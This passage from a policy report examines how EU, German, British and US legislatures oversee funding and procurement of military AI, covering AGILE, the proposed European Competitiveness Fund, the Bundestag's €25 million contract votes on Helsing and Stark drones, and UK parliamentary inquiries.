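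Vague conditions are a greater obstacle, because an auditor, like a project officer, needs a precise promise to check the facts against. Precision matters just as much when the Commission pays for agreed results instead of actual costs, a newer method already used for joint purchases. The Court criticises this method because it found unclear targets and a risk of paying twice in the EU's pandemic recovery fund. The method could still be useful for AI projects if one of the agreed results were a maximum false-alarm rate in an independent test.

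Parliament cannot order such an audit, because the Court chooses what to audit, but members can suggest one. They could also use the discharge resolution to ask the Commission how many ethics conditions it has verified. The Fund's first projects began in early 2023. As they finish, auditors will be able to compare what each consortium promised with what it built.

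## AGILE and the proposed European Competitiveness Fund: the same research under new rules

While the Fund's first projects were still running, Parliament and the Council opened civilian programmes to defence, loosened the Fund's own procedures and created AGILE, which gives fast grants to small defence companies. The Commission has also proposed merging the Fund into a much larger European Competitiveness Fund from 2028. Parliament had no vote on the SAFE loans, but it votes on all of these laws, so each gives it a chance to keep, improve or drop the existing checks on military AI.

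### AGILE's four-month deadline

AGILE, the Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation, has €115 million for 2027, about a tenth of what the EDF awards in a year. The European Commission's proposal, *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026), is dated 25 March. Negotiators reached a deal on 15 July, and Parliament approved it on 6 October by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). The Council adopted the regulation on 12 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026). The process took six and a half months from proposal to adoption, compared with almost three years for the EDF Regulation. The first call for proposals is due in early 2027, according to Şeker's *AB, savunma inovasyonunu 115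 milyon avroluk programla destekleyecek* (2026), a report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

The final compromise text is annexed to the Council of the EU's *Letter to the Chairs of the European Parliament's SEDE and ITRE Committees* (2026), sent in July. Under its terms a small or medium-sized company can apply alone, whereas the Fund normally requires three organisations from three countries. The EU can pay the full cost, as a lump sum where possible. The text sets these time limits:

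- A grant can cover work that began up to three months before the call closed.
- Each work programme sets the deadlines for telling applicants the first results and for deciding on awards.
- The Commission should complete its final evaluation within four months of the application deadline.
- The armed forces should be able to use the product within one to three years.

The four-month period appears only in a recital, so it guides the Commission but does not bind it. The corresponding article requires the Commission to finish "without undue delay".

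The Commission saves time mainly by postponing checks until after the award. It first reads a short summary of each proposal and then scores the proposal itself. At this stage it can accept a company's own declaration of eligibility without asking for documents. Once the member states' committee has voted on the award, the Commission can sign the contract. It then completes the evaluation and must terminate the contract if the company turns out to be ineligible. It pays nothing until the evaluation is complete.

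The funding ban on autonomous weapons is one of the eligibility rules. A company could therefore declare that its drone complies, win an award and sign a contract before any official has studied how the drone selects its targets. The payment rule would protect the EU's money, but an official who found a problem would have to cancel a signed contract rather than reject a proposal, and would want to be surer before doing so.

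### Who sets the challenges

Most of AGILE's calls will be "challenges", which describe a military need and leave the solution to the applicants. The Commission identifies these needs with the member states, and Parliament has no role in choosing them. The Commission starts from the same Capability Development Plan as the Fund and gives priority to the needs with the broadest support. The European Defence Agency, the EU's diplomatic service and associated countries, which can include Norway and Ukraine, help identify them. The Commission may also take advice from large defence companies, provided this does not put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

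Governments have the same veto over the work programme and the awards as they do in the Fund. Associated countries may attend the committee's meetings but not vote.

Under a second route, the Commission sets no challenges. It can invite companies to propose any product that serves AGILE's aims, and decide only afterwards whether to give a grant, place an order or use another kind of funding. The rule on functional requirements does not apply to this route, so the Commission could not set a condition such as a test on a realistic mix of tanks and lorries until the second stage, when it asks the successful applicants to adjust their proposals.

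### The ban stays and the ethics review goes

AGILE's ban on autonomous weapons repeats the Fund's almost word for word, including the exception for early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The negotiators dropped the Council's chain-of-command test, so officials will not have to apply two definitions. But the weaknesses of the Fund's ban carry over, and a drone that attacks tanks without human approval remains eligible for funding.

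EU drafters usually mark passages inserted during negotiations with an extra letter. In the July text, the ban, the committee's vote on awards and the duty to report to Parliament all have such letters. Parliament and the Council therefore probably added these provisions to the Commission's proposal, or at least changed them. Parliament and the Council also excluded all work related to cluster munitions, whereas the Fund's law leaves it unclear whether such work is excluded.

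A recital limits how thoroughly the Commission is supposed to check compliance with the ban on autonomous weapons. Under it, the Commission should spare applicants "undue administrative burden", and evaluating this requirement "should not cause delays". An official who has doubts about a drone's controls in the fourth month could cite this recital as a reason not to pursue them.

AGILE has no equivalent of the ethics review under Article 7 of the EDF Regulation. The Commission could still ask companies for an ethics self-assessment, since its guide for applicants covers several programmes, but AGILE does not require it to have the answers reviewed.

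A start-up could apply to AGILE with the reconnaissance drone that finds targets for an artillery unit. The ban would not apply, because the drone does not fire anything. Under the Fund's rules, the start-up would at least have to consider whether its AI belongs to a weapon system and, if so, explain how people keep control. Under AGILE, the Commission scores the proposal on its potential for disruption, its quality and its military impact, which includes cost, speed of delivery and readiness for use. An expert could argue that a drone with many false alarms is not ready for use, but the law does not require anyone to ask for the error rate.

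AGILE does better than the Fund on testing. It can pay for repeated field tests with soldiers under realistic conditions, and its recitals call member states' involvement crucial, from setting the test requirements to judging the results. A government that used this role to demand a realistic share of civilian vehicles in the tests would learn more than an ethics expert can learn from a written proposal, because the Fund's review happens before the product exists. Whether anyone measures false alarms will depend on which requirements governments choose.

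AGILE has stricter ownership rules than the Fund. It excludes any company controlled by a non-associated country, even if the company's home government offers the kind of guarantees that kept Milrem eligible. According to the recitals, such guarantees take too long. The Commission therefore needs more information about a company's ownership than about how its software behaves.

AGILE also shortens procurement. Member states may treat a contract for an AGILE product as part of a cooperative research programme, which exempts the contract from the EU's rules on defence tenders. A tender is one of the few occasions when a ministry compares rival products on the same test. A ministry that skips the tender could still compare products, but EU law would not encourage it to.

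The Commission must inform Parliament regularly and report by 1 July 2028 on the share of small firms, the spread of money across countries and subjects, the award procedures and the uptake of products. None of these items concerns safety. The law also requires the Commission to judge success "at portfolio level", because some risky projects are expected to fail. This approach makes sense for commercial results, since a programme that never backs a failure is too cautious. But it is the wrong way to judge safety, because one recognition system that mistakes lorries for tanks can do harm even if forty other products work well.

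### Civilian programmes open to defence

Until recently, Horizon Europe could fund only work with an exclusive focus on civil applications. Regulation (EU) 2025/2653, which officials call the defence "mini-omnibus" because it amends several laws, made the first exceptions. Parliament approved it on 16 December 2025. The Left group had tabled an amendment to reject the proposal, but the plenary adopted only the compromise that negotiators had agreed with the Council, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2025). The Council adopted the law two days later, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts interinstitutional agreement on ‘mini-omnibus for defence’* (2025).

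| Law | Programme | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2025/2653 | Horizon Europe | The European Innovation Council may support dual-use products and buy shares in companies with critical defence technologies |
| Regulation 2025/2653 | Digital Europe, the EU's programme for digital infrastructure | Support for dual-use projects, and for large AI computing centres |
| Regulation 2025/2653 | European Defence Fund | Ukraine can take part; work programmes set the criteria and procedures for disruptive technologies; outside money can flow in |
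| Readiness package, 2026 | European Defence Fund | Work programmes choose most criteria for every call and can cover several years |
| Readiness package, 2026 | Defence procurement | Follow-up purchases from EU-funded research can avoid a tender |

The exception in Horizon Europe covers only the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which backs start-ups with risky ideas. The rest of the programme remains civilian. Grants and ordinary investments may go to products with potential military uses if they also advance a civilian use. Only a separate scheme for growing companies may finance defence technology as such. The Commission must include these exceptions in its monitoring of Horizon Europe.

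In June 2026 the Commission used its new freedom to amend the Innovation Council's work programme and open a €100 million call for defence companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026). The call includes drones, counter-drone systems and air defence. Each company can receive up to €30 million in equity, so the call could finance as few as three companies. Until then the EU had invested in defence companies only indirectly, through private funds.

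The existing checks are poorly suited to equity investment. An ethics review examines a project that a consortium has described in writing, but shares finance the whole company, including products it has not yet designed. If the Innovation Council invested in a maker of counter-drone guns, the company could later adapt its targeting software to shoot at people without needing a new EU grant, so the EU would have no new proposal to review. As a shareholder, the EU could negotiate a say over such a change, or at least a right to know about it.

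Regulation 2025/2653 does not apply the Fund's ban on autonomous weapons to these investments. Any such limit has to come from elsewhere, such as the Commission's work programme or the terms of each investment. The regulation does set detailed conditions on ownership and, like the Fund, excludes companies under foreign control unless their home state provides guarantees.

The same regulation lets the Fund receive money in new ways. Member states can transfer part of the EU money they manage, such as regional funds, and governments, international organisations and other third parties can contribute. This money comes on top of the yearly total that Parliament votes on. The money that member states transfer can cover the full cost of prototypes, tests and certification, which may make consortia less tempted to cut their tests.

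Parliament and Council negotiators agreed on the readiness package on 10 June 2026. Its main aims were faster permits, simpler procurement and more investment, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs strike a deal to strengthen Europe’s defence readiness* (2026). In December 2025, through the mini-omnibus, lawmakers had let work programmes set the criteria and procedures for disruptive technologies, a small part of the Fund. Less than a year later, the package's Regulation 2026/2382 extended most of this freedom to every call. Parliament voted for both changes, which moved decisions from a law it can amend to work programmes that only the Commission and the governments control.

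### What the Competitiveness Fund would replace

In July 2025 the Commission proposed the European Competitiveness Fund for 2028 to 2034. It would merge 14 programmes, including the European Defence Fund, and repeal the EDF Regulation. Horizon Europe would remain a separate programme, and the two together would have €409 billion, about a fifth of the EU's proposed budget. Parliament and the Council both asked the European Court of Auditors for its views, and its *Opinion 01/2026* (2026) closely examines the proposal's financial rules.

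| Subject | European Defence Fund | Competitiveness Fund as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons ban | Article 10(6) | Article 10(6) lapses, so the ban depends on the new law |
| Ethics review | Article 7 | Article 7 lapses, so the review depends on the new law |
| Work programmes | One committee of member states, whose failure to reach an opinion blocks a draft (Articles 24 and 34) | A general committee and seven specialised sub-committees (Article 83) |
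| Choosing projects | Published calls, independent experts and a vote on awards (Articles 11, 12 and 26) | Awards without a call are possible (Article 12); in urgent cases some checks come after the award (Article 20) |
| Reports to Parliament | A yearly progress report with indicators in the law (Article 28 and Annex) | Mostly under general rules for all EU programmes |
| Moving money | Up to 20 percent between research and development | Between sectors, without revising the EU's long-term budget |

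The auditors discuss neither the weapons ban nor the ethics review, which lie outside their remit. Because the Commission wants to repeal the whole EDF Regulation, Parliament can keep either provision only by getting it into the final text of the new law. AGILE suggests that the ban may be easier to keep than the ethics review. The ban's wording is short and settled, so negotiators can copy it from one law into the next, and both institutions accepted it for AGILE within months. The ethics review needs its own article, staff and time, and no equivalent survived into AGILE's final text.

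The Commission's power to move money would change most. The law Parliament approved for the present Fund set separate amounts for defence research and for defence development. In the Competitiveness Fund, defence would share €130.7 billion with security, resilience and space, and the auditors want the Commission to give at least an indicative breakdown. The Commission could then shift money between sectors faster than today, when transfers between programmes need the approval of Parliament or the Council. One percent of that sum is €1.3 billion, more than the present Fund awards in a typical year. Members voting on the law would not know whether it would finance twice as much military AI research as the present Fund or half as much.

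The proposal would also give the Commission more discretion over who receives money. Article 12 would let it make awards without a call for proposals and use evaluation panels not made up solely of independent experts. The auditors ask the Commission to explain when it would use these options and how it would guarantee equal treatment. The published call is also the earliest document an outsider can read about a project. If the Commission bought target recognition software directly from one company, an MEP might have no public text from which to learn that the project existed.

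Military AI could fall to more than one of the new committees, for example when a language model serves both hospitals and armed forces. The auditors doubt whether so many committees can coordinate. A more important question for governments is whether the committees would keep the rule, which AGILE preserves, that a draft cannot pass without an opinion. The Commission also wants three advisory boards, two of them on defence. The Group of Personalities asked for a permanent board of this kind in 2016. The auditors call on the Commission to clarify what each board would do.

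The auditors note that the proposal itself does not explicitly require publication of an implementation report or a final evaluation, which a separate regulation on the performance of all EU programmes would cover. Most of that regulation's indicators count outputs, such as the number of companies supported. The Commission would not have to use a standard form to report when it used the accelerated procedure or how much money it moved between sectors. The end of the EDF Regulation would also end Parliament's veto over changes to that law's indicators.

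Two provisions could improve oversight. Article 13 would give EU institutions that carry out the budget access to the classified information they need for checks and audits. The Commission's project officers, who today cannot always read the results of the projects they supervise, might then be able to compare a drone's test report with what the consortium promised. The auditors read the article as covering them too, and want the same rights in agreements with non-EU countries. The article does not clearly cover Parliament, which adopts the budget but does not carry it out. Article 12 would let the Commission end a project that is unlikely to reach its goals or has lost its relevance. The Commission could use this power against a system with a dangerous error rate if the project's goals included a maximum rate.

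Parliament and the Council have to agree on the law, and the mini-omnibus and AGILE, which they passed in the meantime, both contain recitals that leave the next long-term budget open. In *EDF 2.0*, written for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, Paul Taylor (2026) warns that the proposal could cut research off from development. He wants a separate, protected budget for defence research inside the new fund and an end to Horizon Europe's civilian-only clause. The final sum may be much smaller than the Commission hopes. In the last negotiations, governments cut its proposal for the European Defence Fund from €11.45 billion to €7.01 billion, by Taylor's figures.

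### The case for speed and its evidence

Supporters of faster procedures point to Ukraine. Parliament's two committees argued that fast and cheap innovation cycles had become critical (European Parliament, *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme*, 2026). When governments approved their negotiating position on AGILE, Cyprus, then chairing the Council, said that rapid innovation can be decisive on the battlefield (The Brussels Times, *EU defence innovation programme gains backing amid Ukraine war urgency*). Ireland's defence minister, Helen McEntee, made a similar argument when the Council adopted the programme (The Brussels Times, *EU launches €115m bid to fast-track defence innovation by smaller firms*, 2026).

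Taylor describes a Ukrainian system in which engineers join units at the front, see how Russian forces jam or evade their equipment, and change the design. Industry can field the new version within weeks, whereas a peacetime programme would take months or years. Taylor thinks the main lesson is the short loop between operators, engineers and the people who write tactics, more than speed itself. He doubts the EU could copy it without changing its rules on certification and exports, and adds that an alliance such as NATO cannot match the improvisation that war has forced on Ukraine.

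A short feedback loop can make AI safer as well as more effective. If the tank recogniser fails on snow-covered vehicles, the engineers hear about it the same week and can retrain it, whereas a consortium financed by the Fund might find out at a demonstration two years later. But soldiers notice missed tanks more reliably than false alarms. A crew notices when the software overlooks a tank that then fires at them, but may never learn that a burnt-out vehicle ten kilometres away was a farmer's lorry. Engineers who rely on such reports will reduce missed tanks faster than false alarms, and may increase false alarms by making the software flag vehicles more readily.

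Short deadlines still leave time for some review. If a recogniser wrongly flags none of 3,000 civilian vehicles, its false-alarm rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 0.1 percent, or at most about ten false alarms in a district with 10,000 such vehicles. A team could film 3,000 vehicles beside a motorway in a day, and the software could process the recordings in hours, so an official could read the result well within four months. The figure holds only for conditions like those filmed, and collecting recordings from other landscapes and seasons would take longer. Governments could build that collection once and reuse it for every applicant and software update, but they would have to keep it away from the developers, who could otherwise train on it.

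There is little evidence that ethics reviews slow projects down. In the Commission's interim evaluation of the Fund, the main causes of delay were missing national funding and slow agreements between governments. AGILE removes the first by paying the full cost and largely avoids the second by funding single companies. Smaller firms reported unexpected expenses from the ethics review, which is a fair reason to simplify it for them. The evidence from Ukraine shows that short feedback loops work in a country at war whose army tests equipment in combat every day, but not that an EU grant office would create them by deciding faster.

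Those who want more time for review also have little evidence. The Commission has never reported rejecting a proposal to the Fund on ethical grounds, so nobody outside the Commission can show which weapons the review has improved or prevented. The European Court of Auditors warns that checks after an award may not be enough, but it bases this warning on the recovery of misspent EU money. Taylor says defence research "must not be sacrificed on the altar of speed", but he is worried about long-term research and also recommends faster application procedures.

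AGILE could provide better evidence, since it will run fast procedures alongside the Fund's slower ones for a year. Lawmakers asked the Commission to assess whether future programmes should adopt AGILE's accelerated awards. The report is due by 1 July 2028, but the Competitiveness Fund, which has its own accelerated procedure, is supposed to start six months earlier. The report will compare the speed of the awards and count the products that armies take up, but the law does not require the Commission to record how many of those products failed in use.

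## Germany and the United Kingdom: a vote on contracts and inquiries without one

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, votes on individual defence contracts, whereas the European Parliament has no vote on individual defence research projects. The Bundestag's Budget Committee can stop any contract worth more than €25 million, and in February 2026 it had to decide on the first drones that German forces have bought purely for attack. British members of Parliament (MPs) have no such vote. They and members of the House of Lords examine military AI through inquiries. Ministers must respond to these inquiries but need not follow their recommendations.

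### The 25 million euro rule

Germany's Federal Budget Code requires the Defence Ministry to submit large procurement, development and operating contracts to the Budget Committee, and they have no legal effect until the committee approves them. The committee introduced the requirement by its own decision in May 1981, after the costs of the Tornado combat aircraft exceeded the budget, according to *Verträge mit einem Finanzvolumen von über 25 Millionen Euro* (2024), an opinion by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste).

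For four decades the rule was only parliamentary practice. In 2022 the government proposed to write it into law, but only for contracts paid from the new €100 billion special fund for the armed forces, and with no consequence for a minister who ignored it. The Budget Committee extended the rule to the ordinary defence budget and added the clause that leaves unapproved contracts without effect.

The original threshold was 50 million Deutschmarks, or €25.6 million. Prices have more than doubled since 1981, so the rule now covers projects that are much smaller in real terms. The committee received 97 submissions in 2024 and 103, worth more than €83.5 billion, in 2025, according to ministry figures in *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), a running record by the defence news service Großwald. The threshold for a vote has stayed the same. The government raised other value limits for armed forces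 orders from August 2025, but those concern how officials award contracts, according to a Bundestag report on the law to speed up procurement. On 4 November 2026 the committee approved six more submissions under the €25 million rule, worth almost €1.5 billion, according to hartpunkt's *1,5 Milliarden Euro* (2026).

Members receive much better information than their colleagues in the European Parliament. The research service concluded that the ministry must submit the full contract and every annex it refers to, such as the description of what the company must deliver, the payment plan and the milestones. Security and trade secrets rarely justify holding an annex back, because the committee normally meets in private and the Bundestag has its own secrecy rules. Members could therefore check whether a contract for a tank recogniser sets a maximum false-alarm rate. However, the opinion does not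 bind the ministry, and the research service wrote it because a member had asked whether the annexes belonged in the file.

### Six days to read the file

The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2026), dated 19 February, lists 25 items for the sitting of 25 February, including the office files of former chancellor Gerhard Schröder, aid for shipping and student grants. Eight items concern defence, and the same five rapporteurs, one from each parliamentary group, were responsible for all eight.

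Members also had six days' notice of the last sitting of 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2025). At that sitting they approved 30 projects worth €50 billion (Chomsky, *Bundestag budget committee approves €50 billion funding for 30 Bundeswehr modernisation projects*). A rapporteur who first saw the files with the agenda would have had to read five a day, including over the weekend. Rapporteurs often know about a project earlier, and newspapers reported the drone order two weeks before the February vote. But the formal request can still come late. The ministry asked the committee to approve attack drones from a third supplier, Rheinmetall, only the week before the planned vote, according to a *Spiegel* report that Tassev summarised in the newspaper *junge Welt*.

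The members cannot rewrite a contract, because the ministry submits it only after finishing negotiations. They can approve it, refuse it, postpone it or attach conditions in a binding resolution called a *Maßgabebeschluss*. Großwald describes such resolutions as now the default and gives examples of what members have achieved. In April 2026 they paused an order for tank containers, worth about €263 million, after the unit price had risen 105 percent. In July they approved four frigates on condition that the ministry report every quarter, control costs, consider subcontractors from a cancelled programme and take delivery of the first ship by December 2029.

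### The contracts with Helsing and Stark

The two February contracts were for loitering munitions, the kind of drone Milrem mounted on its ground robot. Helsing of Munich makes the HX-2, and Stark Defence of Berlin makes the Virtus. The first deliveries should go to the German brigade in Lithuania from early 2027.

| | Helsing HX-2 | Stark Virtus |
|---|---|---|
| First order | About €269 million | About €269 million |
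| Drones in the first order | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| Average cost per drone | About €63,000 | About €122,000 |
| Possible total in the ministry's plan | €1.46 billion | €2.86 billion |
| Committee's cap | €1 billion | €1 billion |

The quantities come from Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*. The possible totals come from a *Financial Times* report cited by Tobias Pflüger, a former Bundestag member for the Left party who writes for the antimilitarist research group IMI. The average costs were calculated by division and will be too high if the orders also cover launchers or training.

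The committee approved the first orders and capped each contract at €1 billion. It also required the ministry to report on future spending under the seven-year agreements, according to DroneXL (2026). Published accounts differ on when the ministry needs another vote. Großwald describes a new vote for every further order, but Table.Media's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) describes one only for orders above the cap. DroneXL gives a limit of €2 billion for both companies together, which is closer to Table.Media's account.

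On that less strict reading, the ministry can still order about €730 million of drones from each company without asking again. Without the cap, it could have spent €4.3 billion after a single vote. The members therefore kept a second decision on about €2.3 billion, more than half of the total. No parliamentary body has gained comparable control over the European Defence Fund.

The cap matters because the committee approved the drones before the armed forces had finished testing them. The first test campaign with live strikes apparently ended in September 2026, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026). In early November the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that technical qualification was still a few weeks away and that the warhead was being tested. Deliveries depend on acceptance trials, so the ministry can reject drones that fail. If the trials go badly, the cap limits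 how much more the ministry can order before members get another say.

### Price, ownership and missing autonomy

None of the reported conditions concerns what the drones may do without an operator. The Greens brought up American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark, and much of the public debate before the vote was about whether the drones worked. Pflüger lists the complaints in the press. By one newspaper's account, a Ukrainian unit hit or narrowly missed its targets in about 40 percent of its missions with Helsing's drones and lost almost one in five drones at launch to jamming or technical faults. Helsing answered that the first documented hit rates were encouraging and that it was too early to draw conclusions. A Stark drone reportedly missed its target several times in German tests.

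These reports mentioned AI as a missing feature. Pflüger cites a Bloomberg article reporting that the HX-2 drones in Ukraine lacked AI components that should have let them fly without a pilot, while jamming near the front cut their links to the operators. The army saw this as a defect to repair. The funding ban on lethal autonomous weapons would also matter in this situation, because a drone that has lost its operator must either abandon the attack or finish it by itself. When Helsing presented the HX-2 in 2024, it advertised that the drone could find and attack targets without a continuous data link, with an operator "in or on the loop", meaning that a person either approves the attack or only supervises it. Under the Fund's rules, the company would have had to explain to ethics reviewers how people keep control. The German rule does not require this explanation, and the EU ban does not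 cover purchases from the national budget.

Pflüger objects that the ministry dropped the ethical criteria for use that were central to Germany's debate on armed drones in 2020 and 2021, though he thinks that even then they served mainly to legitimise the purchase. His article went to press before the vote. The committee met in private, so members may have asked about operators without the public knowing. But a condition on autonomy would have taken effect only if the resolution included it, and the conditions that became public deal with money and reporting.

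The public performance figures would not have shown how dangerous the software is to civilians either. According to hartpunkt, the armed forces apparently expect a hit rate of at least 25 percent in combat. At 25 percent, if soldiers launched all 4,300 HX-2 drones, about 1,075 would hit their targets and 3,225 would not. The hit rate does not distinguish drones that crash in a field from drones that strike the wrong vehicle, and an overseer could judge the danger to civilians only from the second group.

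The drones will also change after the vote. The ministry wants an innovation clause that keeps their technology up to date for years, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). The clause makes sense in a war where jamming methods change within weeks. But an update that let the drone pick its own targets when the link to its operator fails might cost little, and it would not by itself bring the contract back to the committee if it stayed below the cap. Members could have required the ministry to report every change in the operator's role, as they did for spending.

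### What never reaches the committee

The rule applies to contracts above €25 million within the Defence Ministry's remit. A €10 million study on recognising vehicles in drone video would not need a vote, although its engineers would choose the test data. Companies can also pay for development themselves. Helsing and Stark both had private backers, and their engineers had already made most of the decisions about their drones before the committee first decided on the contracts for series production.

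The rule also does not cover research grants from other ministries, whatever their size, because they are not Defence Ministry contracts. The Bundestag approves the money for them as part of the yearly budget, which gives it much less detailed control than a vote on each project. According to the Bundestag's *Haushalt 2027* (2026), the Budget Committee moved some money within the 2027 defence budget but kept the government's proposed total of €109.75 billion. If the Defence Ministry signed a development contract worth more than €25 million to co-finance an EU-funded vehicle such as the iMUGS2 robot, the committee would presumably have to approve the contract, but it has no vote on the EU grant.

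Large state investments can reach the committee by another route. In June 2026 the committee approved the purchase of 40 percent of the tank maker KNDS through the state bank KfW, for up to €7.2 billion. In November, government sources said that Berlin had agreed in principle to buy 50 percent for less than that amount. Großwald leaves open whether the changed deal needs a new vote.

Small equity stakes attract less attention but may matter more for AI. Germany and the United Kingdom both invest in the NATO Innovation Fund, which 24 allies set up with €1 billion. In 2024 it bought a stake in ARX Robotics, a Munich maker of uncrewed ground vehicles. The fund's managers choose the companies, so neither parliament votes on these investments. The terms of a share purchase usually concern ownership and returns.

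### Plans to replace the rule

Officials and members of the governing parties want to change the procedure because it takes time. Annette Lehnigk-Emden, the head of the procurement agency, reopened the debate in August 2025, according to Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025). In September 2026 Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the Defence Committee, proposed abolishing the submissions and, in return, giving Parliament a body to oversee defence planning from an earlier stage. *Bessere Rüstungskontrolle*, an article in the reservists' magazine *loyal*, reports a "surprising" convergence among the parliamentary groups when the magazine asked them about better control in November.

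Röwekamp's idea has merit for AI. At the planning stage, members could ask for a maximum false-alarm rate or a confirmation step before a company designs the product, whereas in February they could only accept or reject finished drones. But if members had no veto, officials could carry on as before, as they can after hearings in the European Parliament's committees. The cap on the drone contracts worked because the ministry needed the committee's approval. The Bundestag could examine the requirements early and vote on the contract later, though this would save less time than abolition. It could perhaps raise the threshold for ordinary goods such as tank containers and keep the present one for weapons with autonomous functions.

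### The British inquiries

British governments sign defence contracts without a parliamentary vote. MPs approve the Ministry of Defence's spending in large blocks called Estimates, and the Commons last refused an Estimate in 1919. Parliament's influence over military AI therefore depends on select committees, which take evidence in public and publish recommendations.

The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, chaired by Lord Lisvane, a former clerk of the Commons, held the fullest inquiry. In its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee concluded that the government had fallen short of its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". It asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep people in control throughout a weapon's life and seek an international ban on AI in nuclear command. It also found that the ministry's procurement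 staff lacked skills in software and data. The committee argued that Parliament needs enough information and debating time for scrutiny, and that ministers should not use secrecy to avoid being held to account.

The government replied in February 2024. It refused to adopt a definition, arguing that campaigners would treat an official text as the starting point for a treaty banning such weapons, against British defence interests. It promised to keep human political control of nuclear weapons, a narrower commitment than banning AI from the whole command system. It repeated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. That assurance is hard to test without a definition. An MP who wants to know whether it covers an HX-2 that finishes its attack after losing the link would have to ask about that drone specifically.

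In November 2024 the ministry issued detailed internal rules on how its staff must develop, test and manage "dependable" AI. The rules address part of the Lords' criticism, but the ministry had been preparing them before the committee reported, so the inquiry may at most have influenced their wording or timing. The committee could not follow up because the Lords had set it up for a single inquiry, and it ceased to exist once it had reported.

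The Lords inquiry changed no weapon or contract, but it produced a public record that an MP, a journalist or a later committee can use. Lawyers, officers, engineers and campaigners gave evidence that anyone can read, and ministers had to explain in writing why they rejected a definition. The Budget Committee in Berlin changed how much the ministry could spend on a particular weapon, but voters know little about its discussion. Voters do not elect the Lords, which weakens them as a democratic check.

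The House of Commons looked mainly at a different problem, which was that Britain seemed to be adopting military AI too slowly. In January 2025 its Defence Committee published *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence*, based on an inquiry that a subcommittee began before the 2024 general election. The committee criticised the gap between the ministry's ambitions for AI and its habits, and wanted to make it easier for smaller technology companies to win work. This is a proper concern for a parliament, and an army that cannot judge software is also unlikely to notice its faults. But the committee's main recommendations would increase the use of AI without giving MPs a way to check any single system.

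### How the British funds report

UK Defence Innovation, a new body inside the Defence Ministry, has combined earlier schemes for funding new technology since July 2025. Its protected budget began at £400 million a year, and it can support start-ups with grants or contracts. MPs see the spending in the ministry's Estimates and accounts, and they can call the responsible officials before the Defence Committee or the Public Accounts Committee. The ministry does not have to give test results for the systems it has paid for in either the financial documents or the hearings.

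The National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which the state-owned British Business Bank runs with the government, invests in companies with dual-use technology. Its decisions are commercial, and MPs learn about them mostly from annual reports or company announcements. An official can explain the fund's strategy to a committee without discussing how one company's recognition software handles civilian lorries.

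Auditors give British MPs their firmest evidence. In December 2023 the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, found that the Ministry of Defence's ten-year equipment plan would cost £16.9 billion more than its budget. The ministry had decided not to publish its own account of the plan that year, so the public learned the figure from the auditors. The Office could examine AI projects in the same way and check whether the ministry had followed its own testing rules. Like those of the European Court of Auditors, its findings would come after the money had been spent, and MPs would still have to persuade a minister to act.

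### Following the government's vote in Brussels

The United Kingdom left the EU before the Fund started, but the German government votes in the Fund's programme committee. The Bundestag does not vote on what the government's officials should do there. The constitution requires the government to let the Bundestag state its opinion before taking part in EU legislation, and to take that opinion into account, but a yearly list of research topics is not legislation in the ordinary sense.

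The committee papers show the same emphasis. On the afternoon of the drone vote, 25 February, the Budget Committee also had ten EU documents on its agenda as a single item. They included reports on the pandemic recovery fund, economic recommendations and a proposed loan to Ukraine, but no draft work programme for defence research. The Defence Committee, whose 38 members also meet in private, handles EU defence laws in a similar way. Its agenda for 8 October 2025, published by the Bundestag (2025), included a proposal for faster permits for defence projects. The deadline for objecting that the matter belonged to the member states had passed on 26 September.

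Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, instructs ministers in advance. Before an important vote in the Council, the minister presents the government's position to the European Affairs Committee and may take it to Brussels unless parties with a majority of seats oppose it. Danish governments often lack a majority, so ministers usually adjust a position they expect the committee to reject. The procedure can also cover votes by officials, since governments have brought the committee upcoming votes on the weedkiller glyphosate in one of the Commission's committees. The Folketing could therefore ask the minister to seek a mandate on the Fund's work programme, provided that the minister presented the draft in time and members discussed it in confidence.

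An instruction from the Folketing could change Denmark's vote, which no written question in the European Parliament can do, but it would seldom change the result. Denmark has little more than 1 percent of the EU's population, far too little to block a draft alone. To stop or amend a topic on autonomous targeting, the Folketing would need parliaments in larger countries to instruct their governments too, while the draft was still confidential. A demand for better testing would be easier to win, because the Commission can add a functional requirement to a topic without losing any country's support.

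## The United States: budget lines, reports to Congress and industrial finance

Every year, the United States Congress decides how much the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) may spend on each line of military research, and it can attach conditions to the money. The Trump administration also calls the department the Department of War. Congress has a say earlier than the Bundestag's Budget Committee, which sees a weapon when the contract is ready to sign. The Danish parliament, by contrast, can at most change one country's vote in Brussels.

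### Voting on research line by line

Congress passes two main defence laws each year. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and authorises spending (Congressional Research Service, *FY2026 NDAA*, 2026), and an appropriations act then provides the money. President Trump signed the authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 in December 2025, 78 days after that year had begun. It was the 65th in a row, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The House of Representatives passed its version for 2027 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

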